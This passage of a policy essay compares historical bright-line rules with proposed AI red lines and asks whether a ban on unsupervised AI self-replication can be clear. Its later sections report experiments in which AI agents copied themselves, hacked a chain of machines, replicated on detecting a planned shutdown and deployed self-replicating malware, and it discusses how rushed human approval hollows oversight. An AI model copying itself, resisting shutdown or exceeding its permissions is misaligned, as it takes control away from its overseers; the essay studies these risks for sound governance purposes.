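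The Netherlands has kept the fourteen-day limit while relaxing another rule on embryo research. Dutch scientists could previously study only embryos left over from fertility treatment. On 10 November 2026, the Senate voted 38 to 35 to let them create embryos for research, as Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports. They must still stop at fourteen days and may not implant the embryos in anyone. This is only mild evidence for the strength of the limit, because the main purpose of the change was to study the first hours and days after fertilization, which doesn't require keeping embryos longer than fourteen days.

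Scientists can also work around Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research by using embryo models grown from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. The limit does not apply to these models, some of which resemble an embryo at about day 14. Scientists who can learn what they want from a model have less reason to campaign for a longer limit, so the models may help preserve the limit while reducing the share of research it covers.

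### Three percent

When European governments prepared to share a currency, they worried that one country's borrowing would harm the others. In the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, they agreed to keep annual budget deficits within 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) and set up a procedure against countries that exceeded the limit. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which Germany had pushed for hardest, clarified and sped up the procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, would propose each step, but the Council, made up of the member states' finance ministers, would decide.

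In November 2003, the Commission proposed stepping up the procedure against France and Germany, the two largest economies in the group, and the Council refused. Each of the two could vote on the other's case, though not on its own. Ministers from other countries also had reason to be lenient, since any of them might need the same treatment later.

They did have an argument. In a recession, tax revenue falls and the deficit grows even if the government changes nothing, so enforcing the limit then means cutting spending at the worst moment. *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules* (Larch and Santacroce, 2020) describes how a 2005 reform tried to solve this by adjusting deficits for the state of the economy before judging them. That was fairer, but it made breaches harder to recognize, because the adjustment depends on an estimate of how much the economy could have produced. A 2011 reform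 added a rule on spending and defined how fast governments had to reduce their debts, so a pact that had begun with what was in practice one number now had four rules.

Breaches of the deficit limit could also be hard to detect. Checking even a precise limit requires accurate accounts, and the government that may have broken the limit keeps those accounts. In October 2009, a new Greek government raised the estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 percent of GDP.

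Larch and Santacroce measured how often countries stayed within the limits, ignoring the many exceptions the law allows. They counted a deficit as compliant if it was at most 3 percent of GDP, or if it exceeded that by no more than half a point for a single year. Across 28 countries between 1998 and 2019, governments met this test 64 percent of the time. The rate was 67 percent up to 2007, 33 percent from 2008 to 2011 and 77 percent from 2012 to 2019. Most governments kept to the limit when growth made that easy, but not when growth collapsed.

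Compliance improved during one period of economic weakness, from 2011 to 2013. Most member states were then under the deficit procedure or had accepted a program of cuts in return for loans, and investors were demanding higher interest. Lenders could refuse to lend, and they had no reason to excuse a minister in the hope of a later favor.

The same database contains a small natural experiment on exceptions. Since 2011, a country has counted as broadly compliant with two of the newer rules if it misses them by no more than half a percent of GDP. The average shortfall then settled close to half a percent. Larch and Santacroce call this a magnet effect, because governments tended to use the whole tolerance.

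The EU later made bigger exceptions to its fiscal rules, suspending the normal requirements during the pandemic and rewriting the rules in 2024. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* now needs several alternative tests to determine whether a country complies, including one for countries given extra time in return for promised reforms.

The newest exception is a national escape clause that lets a government exceed its agreed spending path by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year for defense between 2025 and 2028. Eighteen countries had activated it by October 2026, according to Social Europe's *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*. Since June, the clause has also covered some measures to reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels, up to 0.3 percent of GDP a year. Italy's economy minister credits his government with getting energy included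 and expects other countries to use it too, according to UA.News' *EU Council allows Italy extra defense and energy spending*.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a better reason for an exception than most, and this exception has caps and an end date. But according to Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia*, Italy can still use the clause after 2028 for military equipment it orders before then. The permitted excess also does not count against Italy in the account that tracks departures from the agreed path.

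A government can now run a deficit above 3 percent of GDP and still comply with the EU's fiscal rules. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission approved eight of the seventeen draft budgets it assessed. Italy's was among the eight, though Italy was still under the excessive deficit procedure. The Commission also forecast that deficits across the EU would reach 3.8 percent of GDP by 2028, according to RBC's *Еврокомиссар заявил о «критическом рубеже» для финансов ЕС* (2026).

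### The president's last day

Term limits are among the clearest political rules. Everyone knows years in advance when the president must leave office, and anyone can see whether he has. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* describes term limits as precommitments, by which a country restricts its own ability to keep a popular leader.

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveyed every attempt to get around presidential term limits since 2000. It covered 234 incumbents in 106 countries, according to UVA Law. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and about two-thirds of those succeeded, according to the researchers' summary in Democracy Chronicles, *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*.

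Out of every hundred such presidents, about 33 tried to stay past the limit and 22 succeeded. The limit therefore held for 78 of the hundred, but for only 11 of the 33 who tried to stay. The second figure probably understates what term limits accomplish, because some of the 67 who made no serious attempt may have left because they expected to fail.

Presidents who tried to stay past their term limits mostly used legal means, usually by amending the constitution. Others adopted a new constitution and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, or persuaded a court to reinterpret the old one. In Bolivia, Evo Morales lost a 2016 referendum on removing the limit, but the next year the constitutional court ruled that the limit violated his rights. Vladimir Putin respected Russia's ban on a third consecutive term in 2008 by installing Dmitry Medvedev as president and becoming prime minister,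 then returned to the presidency four years later.

Versteeg and colleagues found that courts mostly approved presidents' attempts to stay in office, which contradicts a good deal of earlier scholarship. Exceptions include Colombia's constitutional court, which blocked Álvaro Uribe's bid for a third term in 2010. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that broad popular resistance might work better. In Burkina Faso in 2014, crowds set fire to the parliament building on the day legislators were due to vote on letting Blaise Compaoré run again, and he resigned the next day after 27 years in power. This is much closer than a court ruling to Weingast's account of how citizens police a ruler, and the scheduled vote had given the crowds an obvious day to act.

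Another approach is to make leaving office less painful. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them return after sitting out a term. They also expect rivals to grow stronger in the meantime. This approach did not work in Russia, where Putin kept control as prime minister, but it seems more promising where the successor is a real opponent.

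### Syria, 2012 to 2017

On 20 August 2012, a reporter asked President Barack Obama about Syria's chemical weapons. He answered that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would cross a red line for the United States and change his calculus. He did not define "a whole bunch" or specify what the United States would do.

The Syrian government seems to have begun with small chemical attacks. In June 2013, the White House announced that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times in the previous year, killing perhaps 100 to 150 people, and promised more support for the opposition in response. On 21 August, rockets carrying sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American estimate.

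Obama prepared a military strike on Syria, but the British Parliament voted against taking part, and he then asked Congress for approval he seemed unlikely to get. Under an alternative that Russia proposed, Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals over the next year.

Syria did not have to give up chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, although the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using it as a weapon. Government helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine on opposition towns in 2014, and the United States did not respond with force. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later, President Donald Trump ordered 59 cruise missiles fired at the air base that the attacking planes had used.

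Obama's defenders point out that the threat of a strike removed more chemical weapons than a strike could have destroyed. His critics reply that other governments learned how reluctant the United States was to carry out its threat. Both claims are plausible. Either way, the line did not stop the attacks, and the United States did not respond with force until the fifth year, under a different president.

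Clearer wording might have helped with the small chemical attacks in Syria, but there was little doubt that the August 2013 attack crossed Obama's red line. Enforcing the line was hard because he would have had to start a military action that many voters opposed, on behalf of people in another country, without knowing where it would end. An army attacked with gas, by contrast, has its own reason to respond and doesn't need a vote in a foreign parliament.

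### Lines that nobody tested

A line's age is weak evidence of its strength unless someone has wanted to cross it. Suppose half of all lines are strong and hold in 90 percent of tests, while the other half are weak and hold in 50 percent. A line that has lasted thirty years without a test still has only a 50 percent chance of being strong. If it then holds in one test, that chance rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 percent. If it holds in five out of five, the chance is about 95 percent.

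A quiet period can make a line look stronger than it is, as the deficit limit shows. In 2007, more than 80 percent of EU countries complied with it, and an observer could easily have concluded that the pact had matured. The financial crisis began the next year. The fourteen-day rule also faced little pressure for the first 26 years after it became law. Since 2016 it has held under some real pressure, but scientists have not yet shown that they could gain much from growing embryos for a third or fourth week.

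A strong line can look untested, because nobody tries to cross it if the threat of retaliation is convincing. Historians can only sometimes tell a strong line from an untested one, by looking for plans that leaders considered and dropped. Churchill's 1944 inquiry into using poison gas, for example, suggests that the threat of retaliation and the low military value of gas both contributed to the decision not to use it. The evidence is better for nuclear weapons, because American officials considered using them in Korea, when there was a military case for doing so.

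These five examples are also famous, so they are not a fair sample. Scholars are unlikely to have written much about lines that failed in their first month or lines that worked so well that people forgot them.

### What did the survivors have in common?

The table separates gas from nuclear weapons because different parties had to respond.

| Line | Sharpness | Detection | Who had to respond | Gain from crossing | Outcome |
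|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gas between the main European armies | High | Immediate | The army under attack | Modest | Held, but did not protect people who could not retaliate |
| No nuclear weapons in war | High | Immediate | The victim, its allies and world opinion | Sometimes large | Held since 1945 |
| Fourteen days for embryos | High | Records and inspections | A regulator and the courts | None until 2016, uncertain since | Law has held in Britain; ISSCR loosened its guidelines |
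| Deficits within 3 percent | High at first, lower after each reform | Good if the accounts are honest | Ministers of other member states | Large in a recession | Eroded |
| Presidential term limits | High | Immediate | Courts, legislators and voters | Very large for the president | Failed in about two-thirds of serious attempts |
| US line on Syrian chemical weapons | Low | Slow for small attacks | A distant government | Large for a government fighting for survival | Crossed repeatedly |

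The lines that have held are all sharp, but so are term limits and the original deficit limit, and both often gave way. Ease of detection doesn't explain the difference either, since a president who stays in office past his term limit is very easy to notice.

A bigger difference is whether the people who had to respond to a violation would want to when the time came. An army that has just suffered a gas attack wants to retaliate, and its enemy knows this in advance. The HFEA has no use for a fifteen-day embryo, so it gives up little by refusing to allow one. The finance ministers, however, were judging colleagues whose leniency they might soon need. Obama would have had to bear the burden of a response himself, and many of the judges who ruled on term limits owed their positions to the president.

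The lines that held were also ones that the people who wanted to break them couldn't change on their own. A scientist who wants to change the embryo law has to persuade Parliament. By contrast, a president with a loyal legislature can often amend the constitution through its own procedure, and European finance ministers helped write each new exception they later used. This suggests that an amendment procedure protects a line only if the people the line restrains don't control the procedure.

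A line is probably also more likely to hold when the people it binds have alternatives. A general who gives up gas still has artillery, and an embryologist can still study the first fourteen days and use stem-cell models. A government in a recession has few painless alternatives to borrowing. Most presidents have no other job that would give them as much power, which is why Dixon and Landau want to offer them the prospect of returning to office.

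Nuclear weapons do not fit this pattern perfectly. The United States sometimes held back even when retaliation in kind was not certain, so reputation, fear of setting a precedent and perhaps moral revulsion must have helped restrain it. There are also too few cases to tell how much each condition contributes. If someone was motivated to enforce a line and crossing it offered little gain, the line would probably have held without being especially sharp.

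By this comparison, the freight company's rule against agents starting copies resembles the deficit limit more than the ban on gas. The managers who enforce it also benefit from suspending it, and they would be deciding during the December rush. The company could make the rule more likely to hold by giving the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on deliveries, and by paying for a second engineer on call so that orders don't have to wait until morning when an exception is refused.

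## What lines have been proposed for AI, and what have governments agreed?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the best-known campaign for bright lines on AI, was launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It urged all the world's governments to agree on international limits, and to have them working and backed by strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. That gave them about fifteen months, while Britain took six years to turn the Warnock committee's fourteen-day limit on embryo research into law.

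Two research groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign. By the summer of 2026 it had more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computer science's highest honor) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, work for companies that the lines would restrict.

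### Ten examples

The organizers define a red line as a ban on a use or behavior of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their website gives ten examples. The last column of the table lists the words in each example that somebody would have to interpret.

| Subject | What the line would forbid | Words that need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Giving AI the authority to launch, or critical command decisions | "critical" |
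| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | "meaningful" |
| Surveillance | Using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | "mass" |
| Impersonation | AI that deceives people into thinking it is human | "deceive" |
| Children | Generating sexual abuse material, or manipulating minors | "manipulative" |
| Persuasion | Using superhuman persuasion to manipulate large populations | "manipulate", "large" |
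| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | "uncontrolled" |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that facilitates their development | "facilitate" |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorization | "significantly", "authorization" |
| Termination | AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose meaningful control of it | "meaningful" |

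The organizers say the first six lines cover uses and the last four cover behaviors. But they explain "behaviors" as what AI systems can do, so several of those four are capability thresholds. A model that could copy itself without permission would breach the ninth line even if it never copied itself.

The campaign does not endorse any of the ten. Its organizers say that scientists and diplomats have to work out the exact definitions together, and that the examples only show the kind of limit many countries could accept. This probably made it easier to collect signatures, since a person can support having lines without agreeing on where to put them. But a list of ten unfinished candidates gives employees or voters no single focal point, and so no particular moment at which to object.

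The organizers say that once governments have chosen the lines, a treaty would need a clear list of prohibitions, checks that auditors can carry out and an independent body to oversee both, perhaps modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. National governments would license advanced systems and punish violations. The organizers don't propose a procedure for changing a line, although AI changes quickly enough that there will soon be a good reason to change one.

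### Too vague, or already crossed?

The main objection to the list is that its lines are either too vague to enforce or already crossed. The table shows how much judgment they require. As for lines already crossed, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is not binding, and governments have continued to use AI for surveillance. Fraudsters already use AI to impersonate people.

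*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by supporters of the campaign on the OECD's AI policy website, responds to the complaint about vagueness. It suggests starting with two boundaries, one around behavior that is definitely acceptable and another around behavior that definitely isn't. Experts would then work through the cases that fall between the two until the remaining doubt was negligible.

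The post concedes that this is harder for some lines than others. A ban on "power-seeking" by AI would have to distinguish a system that gathers resources for a harmless task from one that gathers them to gain influence. The post tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in the future. The freight company's agents would arguably have met that definition when they rented servers for the December rush. The supporters think self-replication is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions.

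The supporters want developers to prove, before release, that a system will not cross a line. They concede that the developers of many current language models probably cannot do this, and that a proper analysis would probably show that the models do cross it. They still don't think the lines should be relaxed, just as the operator of a nuclear plant has to show that an accident is extremely unlikely, even if nobody has yet worked out how to build a plant that safe.

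That is a reasonable way to regulate a power plant that has not been built. But companies have already built AI systems into their work, so a strict version of this rule might require them to withdraw products on the day it took effect, and governments would immediately face requests for exceptions. The Ohio nations had the same difficulty when they asked the United States to respect a river boundary that settlers had already crossed.

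### What governments signed instead

Governments have signed several statements about advanced AI since the campaign began, but these mostly concern testing and reporting. The first of autumn 2026 came from Norway and Finland on 21 September, and the Finnish president's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. The leaders who signed the statement noted that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems.

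They asked companies to accept pre-release testing with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is close to a bright line with a response attached, but the signatories did not name any thresholds, and the response would only be a meeting of states.

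The Paris Call followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Governments and AI companies signed it. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating models and to publishing non-sensitive test results. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use.

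The shutdown promise is the closest the Paris Call comes to a bright line, because an inspector could check whether a shutdown mechanism exists and works. It resembles the last example on the Global Call's list, but it would not require developers to stop building a system that lacked such a mechanism. The signatories also didn't say what would oblige a company to use the mechanism. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that CeSIA thinks it lacks teeth.

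The lists of signatories kept growing, so reports of who had signed depend on the date.

| Statement | Date of count | States | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 21 September | 20, plus the European Commission | None |
| Call for Control | 20 November | 32, plus the European Commission | None |
| Paris Call, Canadian list | 9 November | 6 | 10 |
| Paris Call, Dutch list | 10 November | 9 | 9 |
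| Paris Call | 20 November | 17 | 10 |
| Paris Call | 23 November | 18 | 11 |

The counts for 20 November come from Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), and the last row uses Macron's own figures. The Dutch list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the six states listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), but left out Sakana AI, a company on the Canadian list.

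The wording differed too. As of 9 November, the versions published by the Dutch and French governments listed verification among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian version left the word out. The Canadian text may just be an earlier draft.

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organizers had not planned to negotiate an agreement. The UN wanted countries to discuss a risk-management framework that they could use to build their own arrangements for AI safety. Its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". In a call to action, the hosts asked governments and companies to invest more in poorer countries' ability to test and use AI. They hoped for about $3 billion to start a fund for this but named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte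 der Menschheit*.

Starting with testing and reporting makes some sense, because governments cannot enforce a threshold that nobody can measure, and an incident reported under the Paris Call might show them where a line belongs. But this approach delays the limits, and a limit that would cost companies little today could be very expensive by the time the tests are ready.

### Washington, Beijing and the deadline

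The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. On 22 September, the day after the Call for Control appeared, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that the United States would encourage AI and not rein it in, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. The American government still takes part in discussions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris meeting, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat in Bridgetown.

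China's position is less clear. The Global Call's organizers count Premier Li Qiang among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, but they also count US Vice President JD Vance, which fits badly with Trump's speech. Several Chinese institutions have signed the Global Call, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI company Z.ai. Chinese experts were due to attend the Bridgetown summit, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments there from Beijing or Washington. The two governments have been dealing with each other directly and are setting up an AI hotline.

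Their absence matters because many of the companies most able to cross a line on advanced AI are American or Chinese. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, this penalty for companies outside the agreement could be strong if enough large markets joined. But the protocol limited particular chemicals, while the Paris Call does not yet set a limit that customs officers or regulators could apply.

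As of early December 2026, governments have not reached the kind of agreement the Global Call asked for, and they will almost certainly miss its end-of-year deadline. The organizers had also described a more modest goal for the end of the year. Either the UN General Assembly would welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty. None of the autumn's three statements did either. The campaign's own account of its first year lists workshops and talks with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no government adopting its lines.

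In Bridgetown, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop the risk-management framework "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. In effect, he proposed a later deadline for something weaker than red lines. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to it.

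### Banning uses or limiting capabilities

Many governments prohibit specific AI practices. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that the prohibitions it examined mostly concern how people use AI, while the international debate is largely about what advanced models can do. The European Union's AI Act likewise bans uses such as public social scoring and subliminal manipulation.

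A likely reason is that most countries import their AI. A government can forbid its police to use a product, but it has no authority over a foreign laboratory training the next model. Bans on uses are also easier to explain to voters, who can more readily picture a camera that scores their behavior than a result on a test of dangerous capabilities.

These bans may do a great deal of good, but they offer little protection against a gradual loss of control. None of the six permissions at the freight company would have violated a ban on social scoring or manipulation. The company always used its agents to keep a booking system running, which no government is likely to forbid.

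The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, supported a line that a small importing country might draw for itself. In a conversation at the Bridgetown summit, she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale. The line would be sharp because a contract either contains such a clause or doesn't, and Barbados would not need Washington or Beijing to sign a treaty. Using the switch would be harder, because if the country's banks and hospitals ran on the models, cutting them off could cause another emergency. The clause would therefore be most useful to a government that also kept another way of running those services.

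### AI that improves itself

A ban on AI improving itself without human approval is one of the more promising proposed lines, but it still needs much work. Scientists from China and Western countries endorsed it in Beijing in 2024, along with a ban on AI copying itself without approval. Since then, campaigners have worded it in several ways that sound alike but would apply to different systems.

The Global Call's example covers systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration by the campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, would bar developers from designing AI systems to have these abilities. A general-purpose model that unexpectedly turned out to be good at AI research might breach the first rule but not the second, because nobody designed it for that purpose. In the post on the OECD's website,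 the forbidden act is a system copying or improving itself without approval, so the model would not breach that rule until it did one of these things.

"Approval" is just as difficult to define. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), by researchers in several countries, discusses the Beijing line and points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval. Suppose five engineers at an AI company each spend ten hours a week reviewing changes that agents propose to the company's training software. If the agents propose 400 changes a week, the engineers have seven and a half minutes for each. If the agents become faster and propose 4,000, the engineers have 45 seconds. The company has not crossed the line in either case, because a person has approved every change. But approval given after a 45-second review means very little.

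The paper therefore proposes safeguards that would begin at two thresholds. A developer reaches the first when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate its AI research. From then on, its staff should still understand the details of training and testing that matter for safety. They should also be able to detect agents misusing the company's computers, for example by starting an unauthorized training run, and should quickly tell their government about any catastrophic risk that emerges. The second threshold comes when rapid, autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible. By then, the company's security should be strong enough to stop anyone, including its own AI systems, from stealing its critical software.

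These thresholds attach specific duties to each stage, which makes them more useful than simply demanding human control. But "significantly" and "rapid" are still matters of judgment, and a company under pressure will be tempted to decide that it hasn't reached the threshold. The obvious remedy is to define the thresholds numerically.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, describes a dilemma with this remedy. The more concrete a line is, the less closely it tends to match the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a rule might forbid AI from writing more than half of the code for a new model. One company might have agents write 90 percent of the code while people choose every experiment and study the results. Another might have agents write 30 percent but also decide which experiments to run. The rule would stop the first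 company and permit the second, although the people at the second have given up more control.

For the study, interviewers spoke to 25 researchers at universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more skeptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, or they may have absorbed their employers' expectations, and 25 interviews cannot show which. The researchers were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, but nearly all favored measures to make companies more transparent.

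They expected AI agents to move gradually from assisting researchers to developing AI on their own, so there may be no single day when a company obviously starts to automate its research. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems for internal use. If so, outsiders might not learn that this line had been crossed until long afterward, however well it was worded. Supporters of red lines therefore have a reason to want the transparency measures too.

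A narrower rule might avoid some of these problems. A government could require that only a named employee may start a training run for a new model, and that the company record each decision for inspectors. Like the freight company's rule on copies, this would restrict who may act without limiting how much work agents do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends detection tools that could reveal unauthorized runs. The employee might still sign whatever the agents put in front of her, but inspectors could see how many runs she had approved that week and ask her what each one was for.

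## Can a ban on unsupervised self-replication be a clear line?

In Beijing in 2024, scientists endorsed a ban on AI systems improving or copying themselves. The ban on copying looks easier to apply because a copy is either running or not, whereas a system can get better at AI research by degrees.

The clause comes from the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. The statement proposes that no system "should be able to" copy or improve itself unless it has both "explicit human approval" and human "assistance". The clause applies to exact copies and also to new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". The signatories listed in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners.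 Senior Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but the statement does not bind any government or company.

Copying makes an agent harder to shut down. The freight company can stop an agent that runs on one server by switching off that server, but if the agent has put working copies on a thousand machines with different owners, somebody has to find and clear every one. Suppose each copy makes another every hour, so that one copy becomes 1,024 in ten hours. If defenders then wipe 99 percent of them, about ten survive, and within seven hours there are more than a thousand again. A real replicator would slow down as it ran out of suitable machines, but a shutdown that misses a few copies could still achieve very little.

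### What would count as a copy?

Under the working definition in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a system replicates itself if it creates, on its own, a running, separate copy with the same functions on another device it can reach. The copy is separate if it would survive the original stopping.

That condition excludes many things that look like copying. Companies with closed models keep the weights, the numbers that determine how a model processes information, on their own servers. If an agent built on a closed model installs its software on a second machine, the original and the new agent both rely on those servers, and both stop when the company turns off the model. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University therefore tested models whose weights anyone can download.

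*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which the system must copy its weights, application code and software environment to other machines without human supervision. An inspector could check for each of these.

The Beijing wording is sensibly broader, covering new systems of similar ability as well. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested several ways for a small language model to reproduce. In one, the model copied its weights with small mutations. In another, it taught a "child" model from samples of its own output, so the two did not have to share weights. Hintze found that small models can replicate and evolve, but that teaching offspring remains technically and economically infeasible for a large model. If that changes, large models will be able to get around a ban on exact copies by teaching offspring instead.

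But somebody has to decide how similar a new system must be to the original to count as a copy. It might score 90 percent as well as the original on one test and 60 percent as well on another. It would probably be clearer to define a copy as a system running the original's weights, including slightly altered ones, and to leave newly trained models to a separate rule about who may start a training run.

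Self-replicating malware that an AI system writes can do serious harm, but a ban on AI copying itself would not cover it, because the program that spreads is not the model that released it. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three agents running the same model had competing goals for one piece of software and deployed self-replicating malware against one another.

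### Approval and assistance

"Explicit human approval" doesn't specify whose approval is needed or how many copies it covers. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave one instruction to an agent on a machine in Canada. The agent broke into a machine in the United States and installed a working copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had set up all four machines for the experiment.

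A person approved the first step, but nobody separately approved the copy in India. If one approval covers all later copies, a criminal who releases a self-spreading AI has met the requirement. A sharper rule would require separate approval for each copy from someone with authority over the machine it will run on.

The word "assistance" is harder to interpret. Read literally, the clause forbids a system from copying itself without help, even with permission. Its drafters may have wanted a person to remain physically necessary. But every copy depends on something people supplied, even if only electricity. If supplying a password counts as assistance, very little copying is unassisted. If it doesn't, any cloud service that lets software start more software may be in breach. Naming the step a person must perform, such as entering a new code for each copy, would remove the ambiguity.

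### Four cases

| What the AI system does | Is there a separate copy? | Did a person approve it? | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts sub-agents on its maker's servers | No, because the maker can stop them all | Usually in general terms | Not on the Fudan definition, arguably on the Beijing wording |
| Restores itself from a backup | Only if it runs independently of the original | Depends on why the original stopped | Yes, if people had stopped it on purpose |
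| Copies its open weights to a rented machine when told to | Yes | Yes | Not if the person had the authority and supplied the help |
| Does the same without being told | Yes | No | Yes |

Sub-agents are agents that another agent starts to do part of a job. It makes sense to leave them out of an international ban, because banning them would force companies to withdraw products that people already use, and the company that makes a product can still stop all of its sub-agents at once.

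With this exclusion, however, the ban would do little to restrict the freight company. If its agents use a closed model on a developer's servers, neither the ten extra copies at night nor the ones on rented machines count as self-replication. The company's own rule, that only staff may start a copy, is much stricter. It limits how much the company comes to depend on agents, while the international ban protects only the ability to switch them off.

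Restoring an agent from a backup defeats the shutdown if an operator stopped the agent on purpose, and could leave two agents running if the original had only lost its connection. After a real crash, it seems harmless because it replaces a system without adding one. The freight company's board might adopt the amended rule, which lets an agent replace one that has crashed. That rule would handle these cases as long as the company logged crashes and stop orders separately.

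Copying open weights to a rented machine is ordinary technical work that many engineers would gladly delegate to an AI. The result is the same as when an AI copies the weights unprompted, except that a person asked for it.

It can be hard to establish whether an AI agent replicated itself unprompted. In one scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, agents must keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly cuts it back. Starting another copy elsewhere could be a sensible way to do this, even if nobody asked for one. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under this kind of operational pressure. An inspector would find it very hard to say which of those attempts were unprompted, but could more easily check whether anyone had recorded an approval for a particular copy.

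### Eleven systems out of thirty-two

The Fudan group's first paper tested two models. Meta's produced a working copy of itself in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent, according to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!*. The systems sometimes made mistakes, as when an agent tried to fix a problem by restarting the computer and shut itself down.

The larger study by Pan and colleagues in March 2025 gave 32 systems ten trials each. Eleven made at least one working copy of themselves. The two best, built on models from Mistral and Alibaba, succeeded in seven of ten trials. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three.

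The researchers made the task easier by telling each system to replicate itself, telling it where to request a second machine and giving it the credentials. The second machine already had basic software and a powerful processor. The systems still had to work out which files they consisted of, move them, find missing software and get everything running. The larger models had a time limit of two hours.

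A trial counted as a success if the copy was running and answered a greeting. The group's own definition requires more, since a copy that answers a greeting may not be able to do everything the original can, including copy itself again. The paper also reports that a system copied itself without explicit instruction when it came across signs of a planned shutdown while working on another task. Those cases matter most for loss of control, but they show only that such behavior is possible in a constructed scenario, not how often it would happen in normal use.

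### RepliBench and its sequel

*RepliBench*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides replication into four abilities: getting a model's weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping the copies running without people regaining control. Its 20 task families test these abilities separately and never test the whole sequence.

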